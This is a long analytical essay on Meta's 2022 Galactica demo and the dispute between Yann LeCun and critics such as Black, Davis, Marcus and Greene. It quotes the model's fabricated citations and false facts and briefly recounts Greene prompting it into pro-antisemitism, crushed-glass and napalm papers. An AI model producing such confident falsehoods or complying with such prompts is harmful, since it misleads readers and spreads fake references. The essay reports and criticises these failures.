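# Yann LeCun's defense of Galactica and his dispute with its critics

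## The Galactica demo and what its critics found, 15 to 17 November 2022

On 15 November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a large language model for scientific text, with a public web demo where anyone could enter a prompt. Scientists tried it, found true statements mixed with invented ones, and posted the results on Twitter. Meta took the demo down on 17 November, and Vice reported the reaction of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by ..." The argument over whether the critics had stopped something dangerous or something useful continued for years.

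LeCun is a pioneer of deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks behind all language models, and was also a professor at New York University (NYU). A team at Meta called Papers with Code built Galactica and ran the demo. LeCun became the model's best-known defender, though he is not among its paper's nine authors. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at NYU, author and entrepreneur, opposed him. Marcus had written a book on the failings of current AI with Ernest Davis, LeCun's colleague at NYU, who also tested the demo. Of the critics, Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany, described most precisely what he expected to go wrong in science.

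### How a language model comes to write false statements

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, the developers run real text through the model and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside the network) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This lowers the sum of −log p(next token | tokens so far) over the training text. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the string, and repeats.

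That formula does not include truth, which matters only indirectly. People write that Paris is the capital of France far more often than they write any rival sentence, so the likely continuation is also the true one. When a fact appears in only a handful of documents, such as where a particular physicist got a doctorate, the model may not have learned which university to name. It has still learned from thousands of other biographies that a university and a year belong at that point in the sentence. It will usually produce a guess that reads exactly like the facts around it, because a sentence naming a plausible university is far more likely to appear in text than one saying the university is unknown.

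Researchers call this kind of plausible but false output hallucination, a term that was not yet mainstream at the time of the demo, according to VentureBeat (2023). References are especially prone to it because titles and surnames are easy to make up in the right style. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, compared the early ChatGPT, which did not search the web, to a person who has to cite papers from memory. Galactica did not search the web either, though most current systems do.

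### What Papers with Code built

In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) presented the model as a remedy for information overload. In May 2022, researchers were submitting 516 papers a day to the preprint server arXiv alone, and search engines could retrieve papers but not synthesize their contents. They argued that a language model could store scientific knowledge, combine it and reason about it.

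Papers with Code relied on the quality of its training text, while other large models of the time learned mostly from unfiltered web pages. It assembled 106 billion tokens of chosen material, 83 percent of it from 48 million scientific papers and most of the rest from computer code, reference works and databases of molecules and proteins. It trained five models, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters, on a little over four passes through this collection.

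Galactica was close to a base model, which is trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions or refuse requests. The team included some worked examples of tasks such as question answering, but these made up about a third of one percent of the training text. A prompt like "wiki article on" some subject therefore served as the opening of a document, and the model generated what such a document would probably contain.

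Galactica's handling of citations is most relevant to what followed. In the training text, special markers enclosed each reference, which gave the cited paper's title and an author's surname. A user could write half a sentence, add the opening marker, and have the model fill in the reference. Taylor and colleagues also tried using codes instead of titles. They chose titles, which gave more accurate citations, but noted that the smaller models were more prone to hallucinate them.

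They then measured how often the largest model named the right paper. When given a concept, it named the paper that had introduced it 51.9 percent of the time for machine learning and 69.1 percent of the time for 110 concepts from other sciences. When given a passage from a real paper, cut off just before a citation, it produced the writer's own reference 36.6 percent of the time, a large improvement on the 8.2 percent for the best conventional search method they tried. Nearly two-thirds of its citations still did not match, and the score does not distinguish real, suitable papers that the writer happened not to cite from papers that did not exist.

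Galactica did well for its time on other tests. It correctly wrote 68.2 percent of 434 well-known equations when given their names, compared with 49.0 percent for the latest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 20.4 percent, compared with 8.8 percent for Google's much larger PaLM. It also beat its open rivals on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that test whether a model picks the true answer, but scored only 26 percent. Taylor and colleagues concluded that cleaner training data was not enough to fix this.

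They also wrote that the model still leaned towards citing popular papers, and that it needed some layer of verification before anyone built a product on it and probably a search component for fine-grained facts. Meta AI's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, the model card, or fact sheet, that accompanied the download, more bluntly describes the model as "often prone to hallucination", particularly on less-cited subjects. It lists researchers who study language models as the main intended users.

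### The promises and the warnings

The launch was aimed at a wider audience than those researchers. The Papers with Code announcement of 15 November, which Greene (2022) reproduces, advertised a model that could "summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles" and write scientific code, among other things. LeCun went further and, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, told his followers that they could type in a text and Galactica "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything."

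The demo site made large claims for Galactica, then qualified many of them lower down. Bender and Hanna (2022) read the site's text aloud in *Stochastic Parrot Galactica*, a podcast episode recorded the following week. The site said the model's mission was to "organize science" and that visitors could use it to explore the literature and ask scientific questions. It then warned that language models can hallucinate, that they are "often confident but wrong", and that their output cannot be relied on to be truthful, even when they are trained on high-quality data. AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science* reports that every piece of generated text also carried a warning that it might be unreliable. The News International's *Critics reject Meta-trained AI made to make scientific research easier* quotes a warning in capitals: "NEVER FOLLOW ADVICE FROM A LANGUAGE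 MODEL".

Meta had already disclosed the flaw. The critics objected to the use for which Meta was offering the model despite it. It is hard to see how a finished paper, references included, could be useful if it came from a program whose advice one should never follow. TechTalks' *Three key takeaways from Meta’s Galactica AI* (2022), which was sympathetic to the project on the whole, credited Meta for the warnings but judged that the looser language in the paper, the site and the tweets had overshadowed them.

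### Davis's two queries

Ernest Davis tried the demo on the day it opened, using the kind of request that the announcement had advertised. In *Experiment with GALACTICA* (Davis, 2022), he published the full output of two queries and marked it like an exam.

He first asked for a wiki article on the experiment to determine the gravitational constant, the number in Newton's law that sets how strongly two masses attract each other. Galactica instead produced an article about Gravity Probe B, a NASA satellite that tested two predictions of Einstein's general relativity. The article called its subject "GP-B", an abbreviation of Gravity Probe B, but warned readers not to confuse it with Gravity Probe B.

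Much of the article was right. Gravity Probe B tested those two predictions, the physicist Leonard Schiff proposed the experiment, Francis Everitt led it, and there was an earlier mission called Gravity Probe A. But nearly all the details connecting these names were wrong. The article said Schiff was a graduate student at Princeton in 1960, received his doctorate in 1962 and made his career at the University of Maryland. Schiff actually received his doctorate from MIT in 1937 and never taught at Maryland. The article also misdated Everitt's doctorate by eight years. It said Gravity Probe A was meant to house gyroscopes and that NASA cancelled it in 1966 to save money. The mission actually flew in 1976 and carried masers, a kind of atomic clock. This mix of correct names and wrong details is what one would expect from a system that has learned which names go with which subjects much better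 than it has learned the details.

The second request was for an article on the transit of Venus, the passage of the planet across the face of the Sun. The article opened with a correct definition, but then dated the first recorded transit to 362 BC and credited the observation to the Greek astronomer Aristarchus, who was born about fifty years later. Davis's more basic objection was that nobody could have observed a transit before the invention of the telescope. The article named 1882 as the last known transit, directly above a caption for a picture of the 2004 transit. It also listed dozens of other dates, which soon turned into a countdown (1562, 1561, 1560, 1559) until the output broke off mid-number. Davis called the list gibberish because transits come in pairs eight years apart, with at most two in a century. The list included the genuine transit years 1631 and 1639, but nothing distinguished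 them from the other dates.

Two queries can't establish how often Galactica went wrong, and Davis offered no rate, but they show that it could go wrong without being tricked. Other users were deliberately trying to make the model produce bad output. Greene, a journalist, got it to write research papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass and a wiki entry on the benefits of being white. Meanwhile, Vice reported that the demo's content filter refused to return anything for "racism" or "AIDS". A defender of Galactica could fairly answer that someone who asks for a paper in praise of eating glass is responsible for the result, but that defense doesn't cover Davis's question about Venus.

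### What Marcus and Black predicted

Marcus, in *A Few Words About Bullshit*, was less concerned with the errors than with how convincing they looked. His examples, most of them from his friend Andrew Sundstrom, were what he called "pitch perfect and utterly bogus imitations of science and math". He wrote that high school students would love Galactica and everyone else should be terrified. He also had it write a Wikipedia-style biography of him. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reports that he judged 85 percent of the biography false, though plausibly phrased, and complained that a decent AI system would have checked such things online. The figure is his own assessment of a single text, though he knew the subject better than anyone.

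Marcus then predicted that if nobody stopped the model, this would be the "tipping point in a gigantic increase in the flow of misinformation", an "epochal event". He explained why a few weeks later, after ChatGPT's release, in an essay that Communications of the ACM republished. He argued that language models are unreliable, which is no drawback for a propagandist, and that they can produce misinformation automatically and in bulk at almost no cost. Russian troll farms had spent more than $1 million a month during the 2016 American election, he wrote, whereas a custom-trained model could now be had for under $500,000. Most of this argument concerns deliberate deception of the general public, but Black had in mind a narrower harm that could occur without anyone intending to deceive.

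Black posted his thread on 17 November. He had written more than 300 scientific papers, by his own count in a later post preserved on upcarta, and he asked Galactica about subjects he knew. "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative," he wrote. One question was about his own line of work, reconstructing a realistic 3D figure of a clothed person from a single image or video. Galactica answered with a paper that did not exist and a matching code repository, and credited both to Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta. It also produced an abstract for another non-existent paper under the name of Thiemo Alldieck, a real researcher at Google. Real names make invented references harder to doubt, because a reader who recognises the author has a reason to stop checking.

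He predicted that some of Galactica's text would slip into real scientific submissions because it is grammatical and feels real. The text would be wrong or biased, hard to detect, and would influence how people think. He expected Pumarola and Alldieck to collect citations for papers they never wrote, and other authors to copy those citations into their own papers. "What a mess this will be," AI Business quotes him as writing. He did not expect a warning on the website to help, because the text would circulate without it. He called Galactica an interesting research project but thought it useless for scientific work, even as a writing aid.

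Black had evidence for the start of this chain but none for the rest, which depends on whether authors check what they paste and whether reviewers look up references. No test of the demo could have settled that, and he gave no numbers or dates. The Decoder noticed the same gap and raised two doubts at the time. People had also feared a flood of fake news after GPT-3, and it did not seem to have come, even though models of similar power were by then free to download. And if Galactica disappeared, scientists might turn to general-purpose models that were even less accurate. The first doubt weakens Marcus's argument, at least on the evidence available in November 2022. The second hardly affects Black's, since a false reference does the same harm whichever program wrote it.

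Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to Galactica in principle. She argued that a language model has no access to truth, only to "information about the distribution of word forms" in its training text, so it cannot be designed to be accurate. In her view, a benchmark only measures how often the model's made-up output happens to be true. Taylor and colleagues, by contrast, took rising benchmark scores as a sign that knowledge accumulates with scale. On the equations test, scores rose from 0.5 percent for the smallest model to 68.2 percent for the largest.

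## LeCun's reply that critics had misused a writing aid, November 2022

On 17 November, Papers with Code thanked everyone for trying Galactica, said it appreciated the feedback and wrote that it had "paused the demo for now". It added that the models were still available to researchers who wanted to study the work or reproduce the paper's results. LeCun quoted this statement in the post where he complained of people "casually misusing" the demo and ended with "Happy?". A chat archive from the mathematicians and programmers who use the proof-checking language Lean preserves both posts. According to the times encoded in their Twitter IDs, the statement went up at about 15:05 UTC and LeCun's reply at about 17:20.

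Some outlets took "paused" to mean that the demo would return. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) presumed that Meta would release an improved version, and Eliaçık (2022), in *Meta’s Galactica AI can write your essay in a minute*, told readers that the demo would soon be back. It never returned, but the code and models stayed on GitHub, and by Eliaçık's account anyone could load a model with a package install and three lines of Python. Removing the demo therefore shut out curious scientists who couldn't program but left the models available to anyone with the skills and hardware to mass-produce fake papers.

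### The case for Galactica as a writing aid

LeCun made a fuller case in replies on Twitter and especially in the comments under a blog post by Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University. In the post, *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work he hypes*, Gelman (2022) had faulted LeCun for blaming the critics.

LeCun compared Galactica's role in writing papers to that of driving assistance in driving. He posted that it "won't write papers automatically for you" but would lighten the mental load of writing them. Under Gelman's post, he called it a "super predictive keyboard" that guesses what an author will type next, including references, tables of results and formulas. In this view, a scientist who already has something to say stays in charge of every sentence and can ignore bad suggestions. LeCun also insisted that Galactica was a research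 project, not a product. The team had put up the demo so that people could "try it out, find weaknesses, and give feedback".

If Galactica was a tool, he argued, critics should judge it by its intended purpose. They might fairly complain that it wasn't efficient enough to be useful, or that it took too long to learn. Many of them had instead asked it for the benefits of antisemitism or of eating crushed glass, then announced that it would destroy society. LeCun compared this to calling for a ban on kitchen knives because people can stab each other with them.

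He also doubted that misuse would do much damage. People had worried about the misuse of earlier language models, and it largely hadn't happened. Scientists and journalists would be the first to read any fake paper, and it is their job not to be fooled. "Real articles will contain new and interesting science," he wrote, according to The Decoder, and he expected these to include articles written with Galactica's help. He seems to have meant that readers would still recognize a paper with nothing in it, even if it was well written.

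LeCun's last complaint was about how the critics had behaved. He acknowledged that some critiques were informative, but said others amounted to accusing his colleagues of ill intent or unethical behavior, and he felt compelled to defend his colleagues. He attributed part of the hostility to prejudice against Meta or against anything he talked about, and said that most of the critiques came from people who had never tried the model. That may be true of most people who posted about Galactica that week, but Black, Davis and Greene had tried it, and their tests did the most damage.

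### A keyboard or a paper generator

The keyboard comparison fairly describes what Papers with Code had built, since a language model does predict what comes next, but it poorly matches how LeCun had introduced Galactica. On 15 November, the day of the release, he told his followers that it "will generate a paper". Eliaçık quoted the "won't write papers automatically" post on 18 November without giving its date, but people had seen it while the demo was still running, so the two posts were at most two days apart. LeCun therefore gave these conflicting descriptions while people were still trying the demo, rather than inventing the more modest one after it had failed.

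Gelman told LeCun that the first post had made him think Galactica wrote whole papers. He guessed that the critics were worried about people running the keyboard "in autopilot mode" and passing the result to readers who would believe it. The demo made that easy. According to Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022), the site's examples showed visitors how to generate literature reviews, wiki articles and lecture notes from a typed prompt. Eliaçık describes a "Generate More" option to lengthen the document. A visitor could presumably have pasted in half a paragraph from a draft and let Galactica finish the sentence, but the examples were for generating complete documents.

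Even when Galactica was used like a phone's predictive keyboard, its mistakes were harder to notice. Someone typing a text message knows which word they meant, so they notice when the phone guesses wrong, and a driver can see the road. An author who lets the program supply a reference may never have heard of the paper it names, and has to look it up to find out whether it exists. The closest thing to a test of LeCun's intended use was in the Galactica paper, where the largest model completed real passages with the writer's own citation a little over a third of the time. Suggestions of that quality could still help an author who checks each one, as LeCun's comparison assumes, but they are a hazard for an author who doesn't.

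### Greene's hostile prompts

Tristan Greene, a reporter at The Next Web, was the kind of user LeCun had in mind. Besides the articles on crushed glass and on the benefits of being white, Greene got Galactica to produce papers in favor of antisemitism and suicide, as well as incorrect instructions for making napalm in a bathtub.

It was easy to make Galactica produce false text. The Signpost (2022), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteer editors, explained why with an example. If someone types "The reason Richard Nixon decided to invade Canada is because", a language model will explain the invasion without checking whether it happened. Likewise, the most likely text to follow a title such as "The benefits of eating crushed glass" is a list of benefits. Galactica had no safeguard against this except its word filter.

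LeCun told Greene on 18 November that he was pulling his claims "out of thin air" and obviously hadn't read the paper's section on toxicity and bias. The team had tested for both. According to the model card, which a commenter on Gelman's blog quoted, Galactica showed substantially lower toxicity than other large language models, with some bias remaining. But a low rate on a benchmark is compatible with everything Greene reported, because a model that seldom turns offensive on its own can still complete an offensive title that someone supplies. Greene replied by posting his outputs.

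Greene then asked whether it wasn't a trillion-dollar company's job to sort such things out before a public release, and predicted that well-meaning journalists and academics would be fooled. LeCun replied that Greene was assuming incompetence in journalists and academics, as he had earlier assumed it in Galactica's creators. The "literal job" of journalists and academics, LeCun wrote, was to seek the truth and avoid being fooled.

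Greene conceded in his article that reputable reporters and scientists rarely repeat dodgy sources. He feared for ordinary users of Facebook and Twitter, who already fall for faked screenshots of news stories. His best example came from the crushed-glass material, in which Galactica recommended glass as a source of "dietary silicon". Dietary silicon is real, so a reader who looked up the term would find genuine research and might take it as support for the rest. Greene added that he couldn't write true information as fast as a machine could produce false information.

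This is a good answer to LeCun's point about professionals, but it shows only what Galactica could write. Greene had no case of anyone being misled, and a malicious person could always have written a fake paper about glass by hand, if more slowly. Greene also overstated his findings when he wrote that everything Galactica put out was "demonstrably wrong", which is not true even of the outputs that Davis marked harshly. One of Gelman's commenters posted the unedited result of asking for a Wikipedia article on word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which language programs represent words. It is a competent introduction that correctly explains why these lists are more useful than the older method of giving each word its own slot in a very long row of zeros, and it names two standard ways of computing them. One would expect the model to be at its best on this topic, which was heavily documented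 in machine learning.

It is also unclear how leading Greene's prompts were. In a post quoted in VentureBeat's *What Meta’s Galactica missteps mean for GPT-4*, he said that typing a single word had produced endless antisemitism, homophobia and misogyny. If so, the kitchen-knife defense is weaker, since typing one word is hardly an elaborate attempt at misuse. The quoted post doesn't give the word.

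### What counts as abuse

Gelman thought language models were "really cool" and wanted the demo back, but he couldn't understand the distinction between testing a model and abusing it. If Meta had wanted people to find weaknesses, he argued, asking for the benefits of eating glass was a legitimate way to find one, particularly since other people might want to flood Google with antisemitic articles. He compared this to Stan, a free statistical modeling program he helped develop. If someone used Stan to aim machine guns from drones, he wrote, that would be horrible, but he wouldn't call it "abusing" Stan. He would have to admit that Stan could be used to do bad things.

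A commenter whom Gelman addressed as Daniel suggested a more charitable reading of LeCun. People sometimes submit fake studies to journals to show that peer review won't catch them. Many scientists think this proves little, because reviewers assume that authors are honest and peer review was never meant to detect fraud. LeCun may have felt the same about people who fed absurd titles to a tool for scientists. Daniel didn't think the parallel held. An obvious difference is that the Galactica team, by LeCun's own account, invited the public to find the tool's weaknesses, which journals don't do.

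Another exchange in the thread shows the limits of the knife analogy. LeCun wrote that he was scared of machine guns in the wrong hands, which for him included those of average citizens, but didn't much mind them in the hands of a liberal democracy's well-trained military. So he accepted that for some tools it matters a great deal who gets access. Whether everyone should have Galactica therefore depends on how much good and how much harm it would do, and calling it a tool doesn't settle that. LeCun thought that critics had greatly overestimated the risk and undervalued the benefits. Gelman said he had no idea which was larger.

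### Ordinary prompts

The charge of misuse hardly applies to the people who asked Galactica sensible questions. Black had typed "Accurate estimation of body shape under clothing from an image", which reads like the title of a paper in his field, and Galactica returned a plausible abstract that cited a non-existent paper. Davis had asked about a physics experiment and an astronomical event.

The Lean users also got wrong answers on the morning of 17 November, hours before the demo closed. Their chat archive records that Johan Commelin, a mathematician, asked for Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Galactica wrote that, for an odd prime p, if p divides aᵖ + bᵖ − cᵖ then p must divide a, b or c. This is a different statement, and it is false. When p = 3, a = b = 1 and c = 2, the expression equals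 −6, which is divisible by 3, but neither 1 nor 2 is. Commelin then asked about the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a well-known project he had led to check a difficult modern proof in Lean. Galactica described a 2007 Xbox 360 game of that name whose hero is an alien called Rex.

LeCun was right that people were having fun, since the Lean users found all this hilarious. But they had typed in topics from their own work, in the form the site suggested. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, LeCun told Davis that Galactica wasn't intended for the kind of "quick trials" people were sharing. Davis replied that if its creators didn't want people to submit titles for wiki articles, the home page shouldn't invite them to. A year later, Ross Taylor, the Galactica paper's first author, complained that journalists had queried the model outside its domain, but added, "yes we should have known better" (quoted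 in Willison 2023).

LeCun's confidence in trained readers is better supported, though only partly. Black, Davis and Commelin all recognized the errors in what they were shown, but they could do so because they had picked subjects they knew. Meta was offering Galactica as a way into a literature too large for anyone to read, and a researcher using it to learn about a neighboring field would have had much less knowledge to check it against. LeCun's remark about "real articles" also doesn't address Black's worry that false statements and references would slip into genuine papers containing new science.

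LeCun's remaining argument, that earlier fears hadn't come true, was his best evidence, but it is less clear how far it applied to Galactica. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had opened access to GPT-3 only in stages and had added many safeguards, so caution that Meta had skipped may partly explain why those fears hadn't come true. The rival models already free to download do support LeCun's argument. But nobody had yet offered the general public a model for writing scientific papers, so the earlier record provided little evidence about what would happen to references.

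### Blaming Marcus

Gelman reports that LeCun also linked approvingly to a post blaming Marcus. Its author told Marcus that perhaps Meta had removed Galactica because people like him had "abused the model and misrepresented it", and sarcastically thanked him for the loss of a useful public demo, writing "this is why we can't have nice things". This is probably the post that LeCun shared on 17 November with the words "Pretty much exactly what happened". Greene reproduces those words without the post they refer to.

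Gelman found this ridiculous, because Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, had made the decision, and Marcus didn't work there. He assumed that LeCun didn't want to forbid criticism of products, and guessed that LeCun would ideally have Marcus and others hold back voluntarily, out of public spirit, so that Meta wouldn't take its demos away. He found that idea weird. He also doubted that any critic had misrepresented Galactica more than LeCun had by promising a paper with relevant references. He much preferred the official statement, which thanked people for their feedback and blamed nobody.

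LeCun answered that the decision hadn't come from public relations, marketing or even the management of FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. The Papers with Code team was "so distraught by the reaction" that it took the demo down itself. This makes the endorsed post easier to understand, because if the team acted out of distress, the people who caused the distress contributed to the decision. Gelman drew the opposite conclusion, that it wasn't fair to blame the critics if the team had made the decision. LeCun was talking about what had upset his colleagues, while Gelman was talking about who had the power to decide, and Gelman was plainly right about that. Marcus had only a newsletter and a Twitter account, and he used them for the sort of criticism the team had thanked people for.

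Removing the public demo was still a real loss. A commenter called Isaiah, who thought it "paternalistic nonsense" to call Galactica dangerous, pointed out that developers had built many useful functions on top of GPT-3 by trying out prompts. He imagined scientists using Galactica to ask why a paper made some assertion or what would follow from a different example. He thought a public demo was the perfect place to work out how to do this, and that removing it would slow that work down.

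### Judgments from between the camps

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, wrote about the affair the following week, "at the risk of offending both sides". In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (Ng, 2022), he called the research interesting and impressive and said he could see exciting uses for the model, but he also saw a risk of large-scale fakery. Because nobody had a sound way to weigh the benefits against the risk, he thought Meta had released the demo too soon. He would have preferred trials with a limited group of users, to establish whether outsiders found the model useful and to look for ways to reduce the harm, with the reasoning written down. This objection is more practical than most of those on Twitter, because it depends only on Meta not knowing whether Galactica was dangerous.

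Ng agreed with LeCun that there should be less vitriol towards researchers who were doing their best, and he credited the team with acting in good faith and withdrawing the demo quickly. He also agreed that distrust of Meta had fed the reaction. Stability AI, a much smaller company, had released its image generator Stable Diffusion with few safeguards and met little criticism. LeCun saw prejudice in this difference in treatment, but Ng thought it was not necessarily unfair. He argued that Meta's pursuit of user engagement had contributed to polarization and disinformation, that a company's record matters, and that a large company can push a new product on far more people. Gelman made much the same point to LeCun, saying that as a Columbia professor he had to put up with skepticism about a university that had cheated on its college rankings.

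Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, found Galactica impressive but thought Meta had been wrong to promote it as a research tool.

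## The dispute over who ended Galactica, after ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022, thirteen days after the Galactica demo closed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that also made things up. VentureBeat recalled a year later that its answers were fluent, confident and often untrue. OpenAI admitted this in its announcement and called the problem "challenging" to fix. ChatGPT still had 100 million monthly users within two months, by one estimate. Fast Company Middle East later remarked that people had panned Galactica for spewing nonsense, "kind of like ChatGPT".

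LeCun's grievance now looked stronger, since the public had embraced ChatGPT, which had the same fault as Galactica. He raised it again on 24 February 2023, when Meta released Llama, a family of general-purpose language models, and required researchers to fill out a form to get them. Asked why, he answered that the last time Meta had made such a model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face" and said it would "destroy the fabric of society". About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to Llama's weights, the trained parameters needed to run the models, so people could get them without the form.

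It is less clear that anyone in particular applied a double standard. Marcus didn't, because he attacked ChatGPT within weeks on much the same grounds. The people who rejected Galactica were mostly scientists and journalists, while the general public took up ChatGPT, and Meta and OpenAI had told the two groups to expect different things.

### Why ChatGPT got a warmer welcome

Ross Taylor, the Galactica paper's first author, later discussed the launch at length with the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*. Taylor thought that people naturally compared language models with search engines. People use search engines to find facts, whereas a language model gives up some factual accuracy to be able to combine and create. On that view, invented details do no harm when someone asks a chatbot for a limerick, but an invented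 reference is worse than useless to a scientist. According to VentureBeat, many critics said in November 2022 that Galactica's focus on science made its errors worse.

Hostility from scientific users wasn't inevitable, though. Jim Fan, a research scientist at Nvidia, greeted Galactica as "a true gift to science". He expected that training on academic papers would leave it "mostly immune" to the problems of models trained on the open internet. Meta promoted Galactica with the same hope, but people who tried the demo soon found that it fell far short.

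This suggests that the launch claims were a separate cause. In *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025) contrast Meta's promotional language with what they call the model's "abysmal outputs" and look for the cause of the gap in how the model works. Meta and OpenAI had both published warnings about false output. But OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as something to talk to, while LeCun had promised that Galactica would generate a paper with relevant references. A user could disprove this in a minute by looking up one reference.

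Taylor put more weight on Meta's reputation. He told Lambert that the 2016 election was still on people's minds, and that he believed the language-model boom was always going to start at a company with "less reputational baggage". Ng had suspected something similar at the time. Meta had also released a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, which Fortune (2023) described as by turns incoherent, offensive and conspiracy-minded. Vice mentioned BlenderBot in its story on Galactica's withdrawal. So some of the distrust came from experience with Meta's language models and had little to do with elections.

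Llama is a partial test of this explanation. Meta released it three months later, and VentureBeat says it took the AI research world by storm. Meta's reputation can't have improved much in three months. This time, though, Meta offered the model to researchers and didn't tell the public that it would write their papers. ChatGPT had also made everyone more used to such systems, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a bad reputation alone wouldn't have ended Galactica.

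The last difference, a technical one, is that Galactica was close to a base model, whereas OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further for conversation, partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those rated well. This made a large difference to users, who could simply ask ChatGPT for what they wanted. Lambert pointed out that Galactica failed when asked for a poem about a sad goldfish, but did a great job if the request looked like the heading of a document.

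Taylor credited much of ChatGPT's success to this chat interface, though he thought it had several causes. He wasn't sure that RLHF would have saved Galactica, given where it came from. RLHF would probably have helped with Greene's prompts, since a model trained this way can learn to object to a request for the benefits of eating glass instead of writing the article. It would have helped Black and Davis much less, because ChatGPT also gave false answers to reasonable questions.

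Taylor did name one avoidable fault. The team had raised the demo's temperature setting to 0.7, which made the prose better and the citations worse. At a temperature of zero, a model always takes the token it considers most likely. At 0.7 it draws at random, giving each token a chance proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/0.7, so it sometimes picks less likely tokens. This does no harm where several wordings would be acceptable, but a paper's title has to be exact. If the correct token has a 90 percent chance at each of ten steps, the whole title comes out right only about 35 percent of the time. Taylor concluded that people had blamed the idea of generated citations for what was more a problem of implementation. He may be partly right, but given the model's citation scores in the paper, a lower temperature would hardly have made the citations reliable enough to use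 without checking.

### Who took the demo down

LeCun said the distraught Papers with Code team had taken down the demo themselves. Two people closer to the project have since given accounts that only partly match his.

Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, spoke to VentureBeat for the first anniversary. She said Meta pulled the demo "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". Meta had released it without a guide to responsible use, which she said the company had since learned to provide, and had "probably misjudged" people's expectations. If she were doing it again, she said, "we would just manage the release". She still defended the model, saying that it hallucinated less than others because it was trained on scientific text and that she was still getting requests for it.

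Pineau didn't say who made the decision, so she doesn't directly contradict LeCun about that, but they give different reasons for it. According to LeCun, the demo came down because the critics had upset its creators, while Pineau said people might have relied on it when they shouldn't, as Black had warned. These explanations could both be true, but only Pineau's implies that the critics had a point.

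Some of Pineau's account is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record. She described a "low-key release" in which the team put the model on GitHub and "the researcher tweeted about it". Her description leaves out the public website, which listed things the model could do, and the endorsement of Meta's chief AI scientist. She also said that Galactica was "never" meant to be a product and that using it to write one's papers was "not the intent". But Taylor told Lambert that the team had "immediate product integrations" in mind. The team had an agreement with Overleaf, a website where many scientists write their papers, to provide a "co-pilot for writing papers" that would fill in a citation whenever an author asked for one.

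The Overleaf plan is the best evidence that Meta really intended Galactica to work as the "predictive keyboard" LeCun described. In Overleaf, an author with a half-written paper would have requested suggestions one at a time, much as he said. The plan doesn't support his account of the demo, which wasn't built into a writing tool. Taylor also described a broader aim, that people would learn about a new method or find the best result on a benchmark by asking a language model.

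Taylor has explained the launch twice, with a different emphasis each time. In a post that Willison quoted in November 2023, he stressed that the team was "overstretched", with eight people, about a tenth as many as other language-model teams had at the time. He said they "lost situational awareness" and released a base model without checks. They knew what the criticisms might be but lost sight of them under the workload. By his account, they had hoped in good faith that four disclaimers about hallucination would let them show the model "warts and all".

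His account to Lambert made the release sound more like a gamble. Language models weren't a priority at Meta, and his small team wanted to be first, ahead of OpenAI, which had perhaps 200 people. A demo might be premature, but it would quickly show what scientists typed into such a system. The team could then have used those queries to train the model to follow instructions, which would have made it more like ChatGPT. They suspected that the community wasn't ready, "especially with the Meta branding", but went ahead. "We probably took a lot more risk than we should have done," he said, though he also called the criticism "obviously overblown".

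These two accounts can both be true if the team chose to risk a release and then was too tired to prepare for it properly. "Without checks" isn't literally true, because the demo had a word filter. Taylor said the filter caused its own backlash by blocking harmless uses of the listed words.

Taylor told Lambert that he wasn't sure he could talk about how the demo came down, and that people would be astonished if they knew "the true reasons". That is hard to reconcile with LeCun's version, because eight upset people switching off their own website doesn't seem shocking or confidential. Taylor did call the episode "a traumatizing experience", so the distress was real. But he was on the team that supposedly made the decision, and he evidently thinks the public explanation is incomplete, though nobody outside Meta can say what it leaves out.

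### "YOU killed it"

LeCun reopened the dispute on X, formerly Twitter, in August 2024. Amit Raja Naik reports in an Analytics India Magazine newsletter that LeCun blamed Marcus, Black and the software engineer Grady Booch by name for killing Galactica. LeCun said that ChatGPT had appeared only weeks later and that, "contrary to their predictions", language models had not hurt scientific publishing, "let alone destroyed" it, and had if anything helped it.

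Black answered that his criticism had been genuine. "I'm sorry but the truth is that *YOU* killed it, not me," he wrote, blaming LeCun's tweet from launch day. Black called the tweet a big claim and said Galactica had fallen short when he tested it. He thought Meta had been right to withdraw a demo that didn't live up to the hype.

LeCun replied that a negative reaction from scientists had led to the shutdown. "In simple terms, *YOU* killed it," he told Black. He had already had this argument with Gelman, who pointed out that only Meta could remove its demo. Black instead accepted that criticism had consequences, but attributed it to the way LeCun had advertised the model.

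He also anticipated the defense that Galactica was a demo and not a product, and asked whether the public tells the two apart when a demo comes from Meta with "a slick website" and heavy promotion. He argued that Meta isn't a university and that the whole world pays attention to what it releases. He approved of leaving the weights available to researchers because that turned Galactica back into a research prototype. He used language models in his own research and wanted more work on them, as well as new ethics rules for scientific publishing and safeguards for public trust in science.

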